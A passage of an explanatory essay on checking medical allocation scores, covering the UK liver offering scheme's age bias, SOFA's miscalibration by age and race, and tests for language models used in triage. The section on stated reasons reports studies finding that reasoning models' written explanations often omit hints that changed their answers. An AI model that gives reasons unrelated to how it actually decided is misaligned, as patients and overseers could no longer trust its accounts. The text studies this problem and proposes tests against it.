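Readers cannot check for a bias against the young from the published model, because its tables round the numbers too much. In the original waiting-list model for patients without cancer, risk depends on age and on age squared. The table gives the multipliers to two decimal places, as 0.85 for each year of age and 1.00 for age squared. Before rounding, the second multiplier could be 1.0015 or 1.0025. At 1.0015, a 60-year-old has less than half the risk of a 30-year-old with the same results. At 1.0025, the 60-year-old has more than six times the risk.

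In a 2024 paper in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*, Attia and colleagues instead studied what the algorithm did across a modelled population. They found that the predicted benefit of a transplant rose with age. Older patients, even those not ill enough to qualify for the UK list, had a greater predicted benefit than many younger patients with very severe disease (above 60 on the UK End-stage Liver Disease score, which rates severity from blood tests). Seven patient charities cite the paper in a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025).

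This is worse than the case of Hana and Ivor, because Ivor was at least sicker than Hana. A service that defended the score by appealing to need would have trouble explaining why an older person with milder disease should outrank a younger person who was gravely ill. The comparison shows how much age can outweigh the severity of the disease in the score, though it does not describe real offers, since people below the threshold would not normally be on the list.

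Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, went further, telling the *Financial Times* in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant objected in a reply that Narayanan and colleagues added to their article. It said that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver because the score ranked them as having the most to gain, and another 285 had received one by other routes.

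Those figures refute the claim that it was impossible, but they don't show that the score was fair to young people, because the reply didn't say how many of them were waiting or how ill they were. Based on the totals in the ninety-month review, 133 is roughly one in seven of the livers allocated by score in three years. That may be close to young people's share of the list. Only about a quarter of the patients without cancer who joined between 2006 and 2016 were 44 or younger, and patients with cancer were older still. But a proportionate share is a weak test, because the score's stated purpose is to gain as many years of life as possible, and that ought to give young people an advantage.

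### What Sarah Meredith was told

The *Financial Times* report centred on Sarah Meredith, who was 31 and had several genetic conditions, including cystic fibrosis. As Narayanan and colleagues retell it, she found out by accident that the score existed and would determine whether she got a liver. Patients already on the list when the scheme began should have known, because PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme Introduced* told them to expect a letter. Meredith's liver doctors did not know the basics of how the score worked. She learned that they could not override it and that she could not appeal. When she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her that she would not understand.

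She eventually found a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who had studied the score, and saw from it how the score treated younger people, without needing to follow a Cox model. A patient can learn a lot about a score by entering her own details and changing one of them. The most important fact about this score, that it counts only the next five years, is also easy to explain.

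Her doctors' ignorance is perhaps more worrying, because patients will ask their doctors first, and a doctor who believes that the liver goes to whoever has the most life to gain will tell them that.

### The case for the scheme

The scheme had two purposes, and the evidence for one of them is fairly good. Allen and colleagues reported on its first two years in the *Journal of Hepatology*, and Taylor (2024), one of the scheme's statisticians, noted their paper in an update to its advisory group. Mortality on the waiting list fell significantly compared with the period before the scheme (p < 0.0001), and people survived longer after joining the list (p = 0.005). Survival after transplants did not fall.

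The longer record is less clear. The ninety-month review gives the share of adults who died or became too ill for a transplant after joining the list. Within a year of joining, the share was 10% to 11% before the scheme began and has ranged from 6% to 12% in the periods since. Within two years, it was 12% to 14% before and 9% to 14% since. The best periods were much better than before, but the worst were no better or slightly worse. The pandemic fell in the middle of the later periods, which makes the figures hard to interpret.

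It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the score. Liver allocation moved from a regional system to a national one at the same time, so very ill patients in regions with few livers could now get them from elsewhere. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this, along with a better measure of need, explains most of the gain. A national list ranked by need alone might have done as well, but we can't tell from the before-and-after figures.

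Clinicians also defended the score in *The Lancet* after Attia and colleagues criticised its treatment of cancer there in 2023. A reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' article summarises two of the letters. Raj and colleagues argued that young patients with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. Qu and Schmelzle noted that MELD, the older score the critics preferred, has problems with cancer too. Both points seem fair, but neither explains why adding cancer to a patient's record, with the same blood results, should lengthen her predicted survival without a transplant. A returning cancer is a reason to predict shorter survival after a transplant, and stable livers may explain why patients with cancer live longer as a group.

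The scheme may well have saved lives, even though the reason it gave people may have been wrong. If a service can show only that its score reduces deaths on the waiting list, it should say that, and stop saying that the liver goes to the person with most to gain.

### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the scheme in 2025 and asked patients for their views. In April, the seven charities asked it to publish the calculation in a form people could follow, to reconsider the weight given to age, and to look beyond five years now that more data existed.

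They also wanted quality of life to count. One patient described waiting more than three years and being too ill by the second year to do anything but nap on the sofa. A score that predicted lifetimes perfectly still wouldn't count those years, because that isn't its purpose. This is a different sort of complaint, since checking the target against the purpose can't show that the purpose is too narrow.

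The main recommendations appear in PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a draft from September 2025. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties. The draft proposed a simpler score based on need, including measures beyond the existing severity score and possibly quality of life. It recommended that age not count as an unadjusted variable, that patients with certain diagnoses get standard extra points, and that anyone affected be able to calculate a score. It also recommended an appeals process.

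Allocating livers by need would close the gap between the score's target and its purpose by changing the purpose. That is legitimate and probably sensible, given how poorly the model predicts survival after a transplant. The service would promise only what it can roughly measure. The drawback, as the British Liver Trust explains to patients, is that some livers may yield fewer years of life. Hana might still lose to Ivor, but she would hear the real reason and could argue with it.

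The change to age is harder to judge. Narayanan and colleagues list three remedies for the bias: collecting better data, adjusting the ranking so that the ages of recipients match what society thinks right, and leaving age out. They like the last one least, though they admit it is the easiest to defend to the public. Leaving age out of a five-year score would not make it count the years after the fifth. It could also make a needs-based score underestimate the danger to older patients whose age makes them more likely to die waiting. As PSC Support reports it, the recommendation is against using *unadjusted* age, which would still allow a score to use age in an adjusted form.

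Progress has been slow. PSC Support was alarmed to read in the draft that some agreed changes had not been made after more than five years. Statisticians were still working out what the recommendations would do in November 2025, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research*. Around the end of that year, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Patients waiting in the meantime are owed an accurate account of the score that now ranks them.

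### Stanford's vaccine formula

Even a simple formula with no statistical model can fail to serve its purpose. In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California had about 5,000 first doses of COVID vaccine and wanted to protect the staff at greatest risk. Its formula gave points for age and for infection rates in a person's job and department. Only seven of its more than 1,300 residents, the trainee doctors who were treating COVID patients, were included in the first round. They got few points for age because they were young, and they rotated between departments, so they had no fixed workplace to earn points for. Stanford apologised and changed the plan after they protested. Sorting the list of selected staff by job before announcing it would have revealed the problem.

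### How to check a score

The first check is to write down the purpose and the target variable as precisely as possible and look for differences in what they count, over how long and for whom. It needs no data or simulation. For the liver score, the purpose would be "years of life gained" and the target "time lived in the next five years before death, removal from the list or failure of the new liver". The next step is to ask which patients the differences would hurt. A five-year limit hurts people who could expect to live much longer than that, as the patient group saw in 2015 from the proposal alone.

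The next step is to change one fact at a time about a realistic patient and see how the prediction moves. Doctors should write down beforehand which way it ought to move, since almost any result can look sensible in hindsight. Three such tests would have caught most of the problems with the liver score.

| Change to the patient | What a doctor would expect | What the UK score did |
|---|---|---|
| Add liver cancer | Shorter survival without a transplant | Predicted longer survival, in the original version |
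| Admit the patient to hospital | Shorter survival without a transplant | Apparently predicted longer survival, in the 2022 version |
| Make the patient 30 years younger | More years gained from a transplant | Generally predicted a smaller benefit |

A surprising result isn't always an error. Changing one fact can produce a kind of patient who rarely exists, such as a 25-year-old with a disease of old age, and sometimes the doctors' expectation is wrong. But somebody should be able to explain each surprise before anyone uses the score to make decisions.

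The third check is to simulate a whole population, because testing single patients does not show how often a fault changes who gets a liver. The simulation allocates past livers to past patients twice, once by the score and once by the best available estimate of the stated purpose. Suppose the two methods choose different patients for 300 of 500 livers. If the score favours the older patient in 150 of those cases and the younger in the other 150, it is a noisy measure of the stated purpose. If it favours the older patient in 270, the service is following a rule that nobody adopted. Estimates of lifetime gain are uncertain, so the simulation is worth repeating with more and less optimistic assumptions about how long young recipients live.

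The simulation should also allow for refusals, because one in which the top patient always accepts would get many of the recipients wrong. In its first ninety months, leaving out the first wave of the pandemic, the scheme directed 4,419 livers to its main list, and named patients accepted and received 2,389 of them, or 54%.

The last check is to look for groups in which nobody gets a liver. This means counting how many people in each group were waiting and how many got one, with patients grouped by age, sex, disease and hospital, and then by combinations of these, because young patients with one particular disease may do badly even when young patients overall do not. A small group may get no livers by chance. If 40% of all patients get a liver within the year, a group of three has a 22% chance of getting none (0.6³), but a group of ten has only a 0.6% chance. A group of ten in which nobody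 got a liver therefore needs an explanation, although someone who checks hundreds of groups should expect a few false alarms.

Comparing waiting times can reveal a group that eventually gets treated, but far too late. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children in the UK had been waiting five times longer than adults for a heart. The rules had put them behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older. On 2 December 2026, after pressure from doctors and families, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that it would give children much higher priority from the following week.

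All of these checks need repeating whenever anything changes, even something that seems unrelated. On 11 September 2019, new schemes for kidneys and pancreases came into use, and an untested change slipped into the liver scheme with them. It altered how many patients appeared in the ranking for each liver and stayed in place for eight days.

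## Checking the reasons a language model gives

The UK's liver score is a fixed formula, so critics could find its faults by changing one fact and seeing how the score changed. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no formula that anyone can read. A hospital can paste in two patients' notes, ask who should get the bed, and get a name and a well-written paragraph defending the choice. Farid's family would probably find that paragraph easier to follow than a list of 22 inputs, but the model could have written the same paragraph after choosing for some other reason.

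### Why a stated reason can be wrong

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates how likely each possible next word is, given all the text so far, and picks one. If the hospital asks for the choice first and the reason second, the model has already written Greta's name when it starts on the reason, so it produces a reason that plausibly follows that choice. "Greta has the better chance of recovery" is plausible whether or not her chances affected the choice.

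Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps, but the answer still does not depend on the reasoning alone. If x is the patients' notes and r is the written reasoning, the model draws its answer from P(answer | x, r), so anything in the notes can affect the answer directly. A remark that Farid comes to the emergency department every month could lower his rank without appearing in r. It could also make the model describe his lungs more pessimistically. The reasoning would then contribute to his lower rank, but it would not mention the remark that had influenced the description.

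An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the output. In 2023, researchers showed that models' written reasoning could omit a bias the researchers had planted. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic later measured how often this happens in models built to reason, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. In the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time.

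In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then asked the question the other way round, without planting anything in the prompts. They looked for models that consistently gave the same yes-or-no answer to both questions and argued for it each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on.

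Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks terrible in one study and nearly perfect in the other, probably in large part because the researchers counted different things. Chen's team looked only at answers that an outside influence had already changed, while Arcuschin's looked at all the question pairs. A model can go wrong on few questions overall and still usually leave out the influence when it does go wrong. All these models are old by late-2026 standards, so the rates are a reason to test a current model but shouldn't be used to predict how it would do.

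An explanation can be medically sound and have nothing to do with how the model chose, so judging its quality is not enough. Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues have built a benchmark that scores triage systems on the quality of their explanations as well as on their decisions, which is useful for patients deciding whether to seek care.

### How models choose between patients

A model's choices are better evidence of how it allocates than its written reasons. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, 14 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. When they differed only in age or only in drinking, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people, who favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. The models were less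 consistent about dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients who had fewer.

The differences grew when some facts favored one patient and some favored the other. In another set of comparisons, which also varied the patients' health, people generally gave age more weight than drinking, while many models did the reverse. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' age or health. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient.

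The models' answers also varied much less than people's. In the 14 original choices, about 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's answers. When the researchers added the option to flip a coin, people used it in most scenarios, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, but far less than people. Further training on 3,960 human decisions made four smaller models flip coins more often, but over 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had chosen an option instead.

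This study compares the models with "human respondents" from earlier experiments, so it does not show that models overrule medical expertise. Montor's *Greffe de rein, l'IA ne tranche pas comme les médecins* (2026) nevertheless reported it as a disagreement between AI and doctors, as did Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026), which appears to cover the same study.

Newer models behaved very differently on another task. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Seven were tested with reasoning both on and off, making 19 configurations. The task was to give a kidney to one of two patients or choose between them at random. The patients had the same prospects, but one had smoked, drunk heavily or taken drugs before the diagnosis and had since stopped. Of the people asked, 67.6% gave the kidney to the other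 patient, 3.2% gave it to the one with the unhealthy past, and the rest chose at random. The models chose at random in 82.6% of trials.

In a related scenario, the models held the patient largely responsible for his behaviour, with an average rating of 4.43 out of 5, almost the same as people's 4.42. But they rated deciding on that basis as more unfair than people did (5.6 out of 7, against 3.9). Their choice of a lottery looks more like a view about fairness than an admission of doubt. When the researchers replaced "decide randomly" with "decline to choose" for five of the models, the share choosing that option fell from 79% to 59%.

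Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier study to how the patients differed. The earlier models could decide on age or health, which people commonly treat as relevant, whereas the patients in their study differed only in blame. That explanation seems right, but most of the models were also newer, so the comparison can't rule out a change in the models. Either way, a hospital could find that one model moves a former drinker down the list and its replacement enters him in a lottery, even though no committee has approved either rule.

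The researchers also read the reasoning that five models wrote. In 279 trials, a model rated the patient highly responsible but still chose at random, and in 97% of these its reasoning both acknowledged his responsibility and appealed to fairness. This explanation is coherent, but the researchers did not test whether it reflected how the models made their choices. Random choices fell from 83% to 64% when each question was asked in a fresh conversation, which suggests that earlier questions also affected the answers. A patient who was given only the appeal to equal treatment would not learn about that influence.

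The order in which patients are described can also change a model's choice, and no family would accept that order as a reason. When Dickerson and colleagues swapped which patient came first, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in five of the 14 choices, although Gemini 2.5 Pro never did.

### One detail that moved patients down the queue

In a 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center looked for this kind of influence in emergency triage. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) reports that they used records from two American emergency departments, at Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess. They paired patients who looked about equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later got worse, and asked three open-source models whom to prioritise. Given only neutral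 clinical facts, all three models picked the patient who later got worse much more often than chance would predict.

The researchers then added a single detail to that patient's summary, running 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*). Describing the patient as a heavy user of the emergency department made every model switch to the wrong patient in some comparisons, up to 9.4%, in both sets of records. Adding a psychiatric history caused the same switch in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

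Stigmatising wording did more harm than neutral wording every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Part of the gap may come from the medical information rather than the tone, because some of the paired phrases differ in both. For example, "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" describes a different medical situation from "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy". That makes the models' mistake easier to understand, but it was still a mistake, because the patient they moved down was the one about to get worse.

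The models compared pairs of patients, not a full waiting room, and results varied considerably between models. The problem extends beyond open-source models. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that stigmatising phrases in notes steered nine leading models towards less aggressive care, and that changing the instructions did not fix this. The result on race shouldn't reassure a hospital that uses a different model. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* describes a 2025 study of nine models in which triage priority occasionally changed when only the patient's social or demographic background differed.

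A patient's sex can also affect a triage decision by changing the diagnosis the model gives as its reason. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) tested three models on the same headache and vision symptoms, changing only the patient's age and sex. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent young women to the emergency room in 6.7% of trials and men of the same age in 96.7%. The models tended to diagnose the women with a pressure disorder that mostly affects women of childbearing age, and to consider a tumour or other mass in the men. A woman given that diagnosis as the reason for her wait would not see that her sex had affected the decision. Wong tested only one set of symptoms, and the disorder really is more common in young women, but a young woman with a tumour would have waited longer because the models relied on that difference.

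### The one-detail test

A hospital can look for such influences by changing one detail, as in the checks on the liver score, and comparing the model's stated reasons as well as its rankings. Suppose it takes 1,000 pairs of past patients and asks the model to rank each pair and give a reason. The testers then add "17 visits in the past 12 months" to the notes of the patient ranked first and ask again in a fresh conversation. Models pick words partly at random, so the testers also run the unchanged notes a second time to see how often the ranking changes without the added detail. A silent change is a change in ranking where the stated reason does not include the added detail. These results for two models are invented.

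| Out of 1,000 pairs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking changed with the same notes | 20 | 20 |
| Ranking changed with the detail added | 90 | 30 |
| Of those, the reason gave the detail as counting against the patient | 18 | 1 |
| Silent changes | 72 | 29 |
| Silent changes beyond the 20 expected by chance | 52 | 9 |

A hospital choosing between the two models should first compare the number of silent changes each one makes. The detail made little difference to Model B, whose 10 extra changes have a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 and could easily be chance. Model A's 70 extra changes (plus or minus 21) could not. A larger share of Model B's changes were silent (97%, compared with 80% for Model A), which makes it look less honest. But a hospital that compared only those percentages would pick Model A, and about 52 patients in every 1,000 would be silently moved down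 because of a label.

The testers need to read both reasons in full, not just search for the word "visits". A model that repeats every fact in the notes would pass a word search without showing which facts affected its decision. A model should also fail if it gives a different diagnosis when only the patient's sex changes, even if both diagnoses are sensible.

When a detail changes the model's ranking but is missing from its stated reason, the remedy depends on whether the detail should count. If it should not, the hospital can remove it from the notes before the model reads them, then test again because other phrases may carry the same information. If it should count, as a recent cardiac arrest might, the model must mention it in the reason. A model that cannot do this reliably should not write reasons for its own rankings.

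The same method works for one person. If the model ranks Farid first in 45 of 50 runs when his notes leave out the remark about his visits, but in only 20 of 50 when they include it, the remark may well be why he didn't get the bed. The test's main weakness is that it finds only the influences somebody thinks to look for. Some details may also matter only in combination, and a supplier's next update could change the results.

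### Letting the model rank, or only explain

The hospital could instead keep the language model out of the ranking. A fixed, published rule would rank the patients, software would record each step, and the model would put that record into plain words.

The best argument for letting the model rank patients is that it can use information that a formula can't, such as a nurse's remark that a patient looks worse than his blood tests suggest. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models were more robust than conventional machine learning when data were missing or patients differed from those in the training data. York University describes a proposal for committees of language models to support liver transplant decisions, with people keeping final responsibility. If a model ranked local patients better than the formula did, refusing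 to use it could lead to avoidable deaths.

A hospital that used a language model, however, would have no complete rule to publish. It could write its rule into the model's instructions, but it would still have to test whether the model followed them. Restricting the model's output would make testing easier. In *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, Bontrup (2026) evaluated 16 models that give only a probability for each triage category. The best model put 72.1% of invented cases in the correct category, and Bontrup concluded that such models should not replace existing triage software. These models can't give the family false reasons, but they don't explain the decision either.

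A model that only explains decisions can't move anyone down the list, and staff can check each of its statements against the recorded calculation. It is therefore the better choice for allocating ventilators and livers, where written rules already exist. In emergency departments, where more of the useful information is in free text, a ranking model may still be useful for raising alarms that a nurse then checks. A fixed rule may miss something important in the notes, and a well-written explanation can make a bad rule easier to accept, as the research on reassuring explanations suggests.

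The explaining model can still mislead Farid's family in several ways.

| Mistake | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong fact | The letter gives his chance as 45%, but the score was 40%. | Compare every number and date with the record. |
| A real factor with the wrong weight | The letter blames his kidney disease. Without it his chance would have been 48%, still below Greta's 60%. | Recalculate the score without each factor the letter blames. |
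| An omission | The letter leaves out that the score is an estimate, or that it ignores everything after five years. | Keep a list of points that every letter must include. |
| An official error | The published rule promises the organ to whoever has most to gain, and the model repeats this. | Check the rule against what the score predicts. |
| A difference in treatment | A psychiatric history in the notes makes the letter shorter and colder. | Give the model only the facts the rule used, and run the one-detail test on the letters. |

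Hospitals may also want the language model to read the notes and fill in the formula's inputs, because typing them in takes time. That would let the model influence the ranking again. If a remark about drug use led it to record a patient as less alert than he was, the formula would correctly process a false input, and the letter would accurately report the result. The hospital would need to run the one-detail test on those inputs too.

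## Explaining a probability to one person

A hospital that uses the right facts, follows its published rule and describes both accurately still has to explain a probability. Suppose Judith and Karl both need the last intensive care bed, and the hospital gives it to the patient whose chance of surviving it would raise more. Its model produces these estimates, which are invented for this example.

| | Judith | Karl |
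|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival with the bed | 62% | 58% |
| Chance of survival without it | 20% | 22% |
| Gain | 42 points | 36 points |

Judith gets the bed. She would also have come first under a rule favouring the sickest patient or one favouring the patient most likely to survive, so Karl has little reason to object to the rule used. But when a doctor tells him that he would have had a 58% chance of surviving with the bed, he objects to the number and says he is not a statistic.

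Karl has a point. He will either live or die, and no test could measure the 58% in his body the way a thermometer measures his temperature. The hospital worked it out from what happened to other people. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) calls such figures individual probabilities, because they concern events that can happen only once, such as one person's death in the next 12 months. Nobody can repeat Karl's illness 100 times and count how often he survives.

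But a doctor who ignored the model would also be comparing Karl with other patients. If she thought he looked like someone who would pull through, she would be relying on patients she remembered, and he could not check who they were. Karl can ask whether the hospital compared him with the right people, but he can't reasonably ask it to judge him without comparing him with anybody.

### Who counts as similar

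"You have a 58% chance of surviving" is short for "about 58% of the people we judged similar to you survived". *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) makes a similar point about lung cancer. Your risk is usually taken to be the share of people "like you" who get the disease, so it depends on who counts as like you. Everyone belongs to many groups with different survival rates, and it is not obvious which group's rate to use. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

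Suppose the hospital's records show the following about past patients who got a bed.

| People counted as similar to Karl | Number | Survived | Rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs failing about as badly | 2,000 | 1,160 | 58% | 2 points |
| Also about his age | 300 | 198 | 66% | 5 points |
| Also with his lung disease | 12 | 6 | 50% | 28 points |

All three rates are correct. The hospital told Karl 58% because its model uses only organ failure. Including age would have put him above Judith's 62%, but it would also have changed her figure and both patients' chances without a bed. The 12 people in the last row are the most like Karl, but with so few of them, the true rate could be almost anything from 20% to 80%.

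More complex models use data from all past patients, so they can estimate a probability even for combinations of facts that hardly any of those patients had. They might assume, for example, that being ten years older makes the same difference to people with lung disease as to people without it. But that assumption may be wrong for Karl, and somebody still chose which facts the model uses.

A probability can be calculated correctly but based on a bad choice of facts about the person. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* describes a woman at a club who assumed that a man named Franklin worked there because of his race. Whether he was wearing a uniform or dinner clothes would have been a better guide. Karl could make a similar complaint if the hospital judged him by his address when it had his blood results.

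Karl's family may want to add facts that could well be relevant, such as that he never smoked and walks five miles a day. But Judith's family would have facts to add too, and both families would tend to mention only the helpful ones. The hospital should decide in advance which facts to consider and record them for every patient. If Karl's family shows that the hospital left out something important, the hospital should look up the same thing for Judith before changing the order.

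### A score can be right on average and wrong for Karl

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference-class problem is not really a problem, because people can choose a prediction method that promises calibration on the groups they care about. A score is calibrated if predicted and observed rates agree, so that

P(survives | score = r) = r

for every value of r. The hospital can test this by finding all the past patients who scored 58% and counting how many lived. That gives Karl some reason to take the number seriously.

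Calibration is a fairly weak test, though. If half of all patients survive, a model that gives everyone a 50% chance of survival is perfectly calibrated but can't rank anybody. Errors can also cancel out. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 58% chance, and half of them have lung disease. If 48 of the 100 with lung disease survive, and 68 of the 100 without it, the score is calibrated for the 200 patients together but ten points too high for those with lung disease and ten points too low for the rest.

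Developers often respond by checking calibration separately for men and women, or for Black and white patients. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the claim, made by many writers on fairness, that a score which passes these checks "means the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to. Karl is a 45-year-old man with lung disease, and a score that is calibrated for men may be badly wrong for men with lung disease. Checking more groups can't fully solve this, because any model that makes mistakes will be miscalibrated for the group made up of the people it was wrong about, so only a perfect predictor would pass every check.

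Hu is right that the hospital can't promise Karl that 58% is the truth about him. But it can check for errors in the groups where they seem most likely or would do the most harm, and tell him which groups it checked. It should also tell him if it never checked people with lung disease.

### How well SOFA predicts who will die

Real triage scores have had errors much larger than ten points. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,660 critically ill adults at 22 hospitals in the American Midwest, about 90% of whom had COVID. It converted SOFA scores into predicted death rates (counting transfers to hospice as deaths), adjusted them to the overall death rate at ten of the hospitals, and tested them there.

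| Age | Deaths predicted from SOFA | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 13% | 5% |
| Over 80 | 14% | 31% |

A 35-year-old and an 85-year-old could have been given nearly the same figure, although 85-year-olds died about six times as often. Adding age to the score corrected most of the error, with each decade of life counting for as much as 2.6 SOFA points. But many American states had removed age from their plans after federal civil rights guidance. The most accurate comparison may therefore be one that a hospital is not allowed to use, or has decided not to use for good reasons. In that case, the hospital should admit to a young patient that his real chance was probably better than his score indicated.

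SOFA also does poorly at ranking ventilated COVID patients by risk of death. Healio's *SOFA score ‘inadequate’ for triaging critically ill patients with COVID-19* (2021) reports a study by Robert Raschke and colleagues of 675 such patients in 18 intensive care units in the southwestern United States. SOFA's AUC for predicting death was 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.63), where 0.5 is chance. Age alone predicted death better, with an AUC of 0.66.

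Ranzani and colleagues found an AUC of 0.77 for the original score, but in a much broader range of intensive care patients. Raschke's patients were more alike. More than four-fifths had a lung grade of 3 or 4, and most had a 0 or 1 for each of the other organs. A score may work well for separating the gravely ill from everyone else in intensive care but be little use for choosing among people who all need ventilators, which is the choice a shortage forces. In ten hospitals, Hermsen and colleagues found an AUC of 0.54 for SOFA and 0.51 for New York's three SOFA tiers, which were hardly better than drawing lots.

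The errors also differed by race. *Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) examined 113,158 Black and white patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. SOFA predicted too many deaths among Black patients and too few among white patients. In a simulation of rationing, this error wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients, about 2,600 people, out of the highest-priority group.

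*Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in 95,549 intensive care patients. In the top tier of a widely imitated plan from Pennsylvania, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of white patients. Creatinine, which SOFA uses to grade kidney function, is probably part of the reason. It tends to be higher in Black patients than in white patients with equal kidney function, and Ashana and colleagues found that leaving it out reduced the error. Age may also contribute, since the Black patients in Miller's study were nearly eight years younger on average. But a small difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis.

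These errors do not always mean that fewer Black patients get ventilators. When *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* simulated a shortage using 3,707 admissions in Rochester, New York, ranking by SOFA gave ventilators to 52% of Black patients and 50% of white patients. Black patients there had slightly lower scores. If those scores overstated their risk, they could still have been owed more ventilators than they got.

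The 2025 revision of SOFA still has errors, though smaller ones. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* found that women generally died somewhat more often than men with the same score. The largest error was among the one in seven patients with no recorded race or ethnicity, who died much more often than predicted. A hospital that checked only the usual demographic groups would have missed this error.

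### How sure the hospital can be that Judith gains more

Even a well-calibrated model estimates Judith's and Karl's gains from limited records. The chance without a bed is especially uncertain, because hospitals rarely refuse one to people this ill. Suppose that each gain has a standard error (roughly, the typical size of a miss) of 0.05, and that the two errors are independent. The estimated difference between the gains is 0.42 − 0.36 = 0.06, and its standard error is

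√(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.071.

The difference is therefore about 0.85 standard errors above zero. On a normal curve, this means there is about an 80% chance that people like Judith gain more than people like Karl, and about a 20% chance that the hospital has them in the wrong order.

The 80% depends on the choice of model. Another team could have built an equally accurate model that put Karl first. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* shows how far such models can differ about one person. The researchers used records for 3.8 million patients in England to build several versions of QRISK, a tool for predicting cardiovascular disease within ten years. Among women whose risk was 9% to 10% in one version, the middle 95% had risks ranging from 4.4% to 16.3% in another. Yet the models scored almost the same on a standard measure of accuracy, from 0.86 to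 0.87. The biggest source of disagreement was whether a model allowed for the disease becoming less common over the years, which has nothing to do with any particular woman.

Chance alone can also produce disagreement. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained image-reading models in batches of 50. The models in each batch differed only in one layer's random starting weights. Statistical tests almost never found a difference in accuracy among the 50. But the models gave conflicting diagnoses for 1.2% of blood cell images, the best case, and 50% of breast ultrasound images, the worst. For these patients, the diagnosis depended on which model the hospital happened to pick. The researchers suggest running several models and sending the cases they disagree on to a human expert. This would still miss some errors, because the models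 sometimes agreed on a wrong diagnosis.

The problem is sometimes less severe. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found that similarly accurate models of reoffending agreed much more often than the theoretical minimum. Where the models disagree, they propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any model assigns. This doesn't work for a hospital with only one bed. If it uses Karl's best score from any model, it must do the same for Judith, and one of them still won't get the bed.

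The hospital could instead run both patients' data through, say, 20 equally accurate models. If Judith comes first in 19 of them, the hospital can tell Karl that its choice of model is not why he lost. If she comes first in only 11, the hospital should tell him that its choice may have decided the case.

### What Karl can honestly be told

People can easily forget whom a percentage describes. Natural frequencies, which are counts of people, make this clearer. This table restates the estimates that way, assuming that no one who would live without a bed would die if given one.

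| Out of 100 people | Like Judith | Like Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Live with or without a bed | 20 | 22 |
| Live only if they get a bed | 42 | 36 |
| Die with or without a bed | 38 | 42 |

The doctor could tell Karl:

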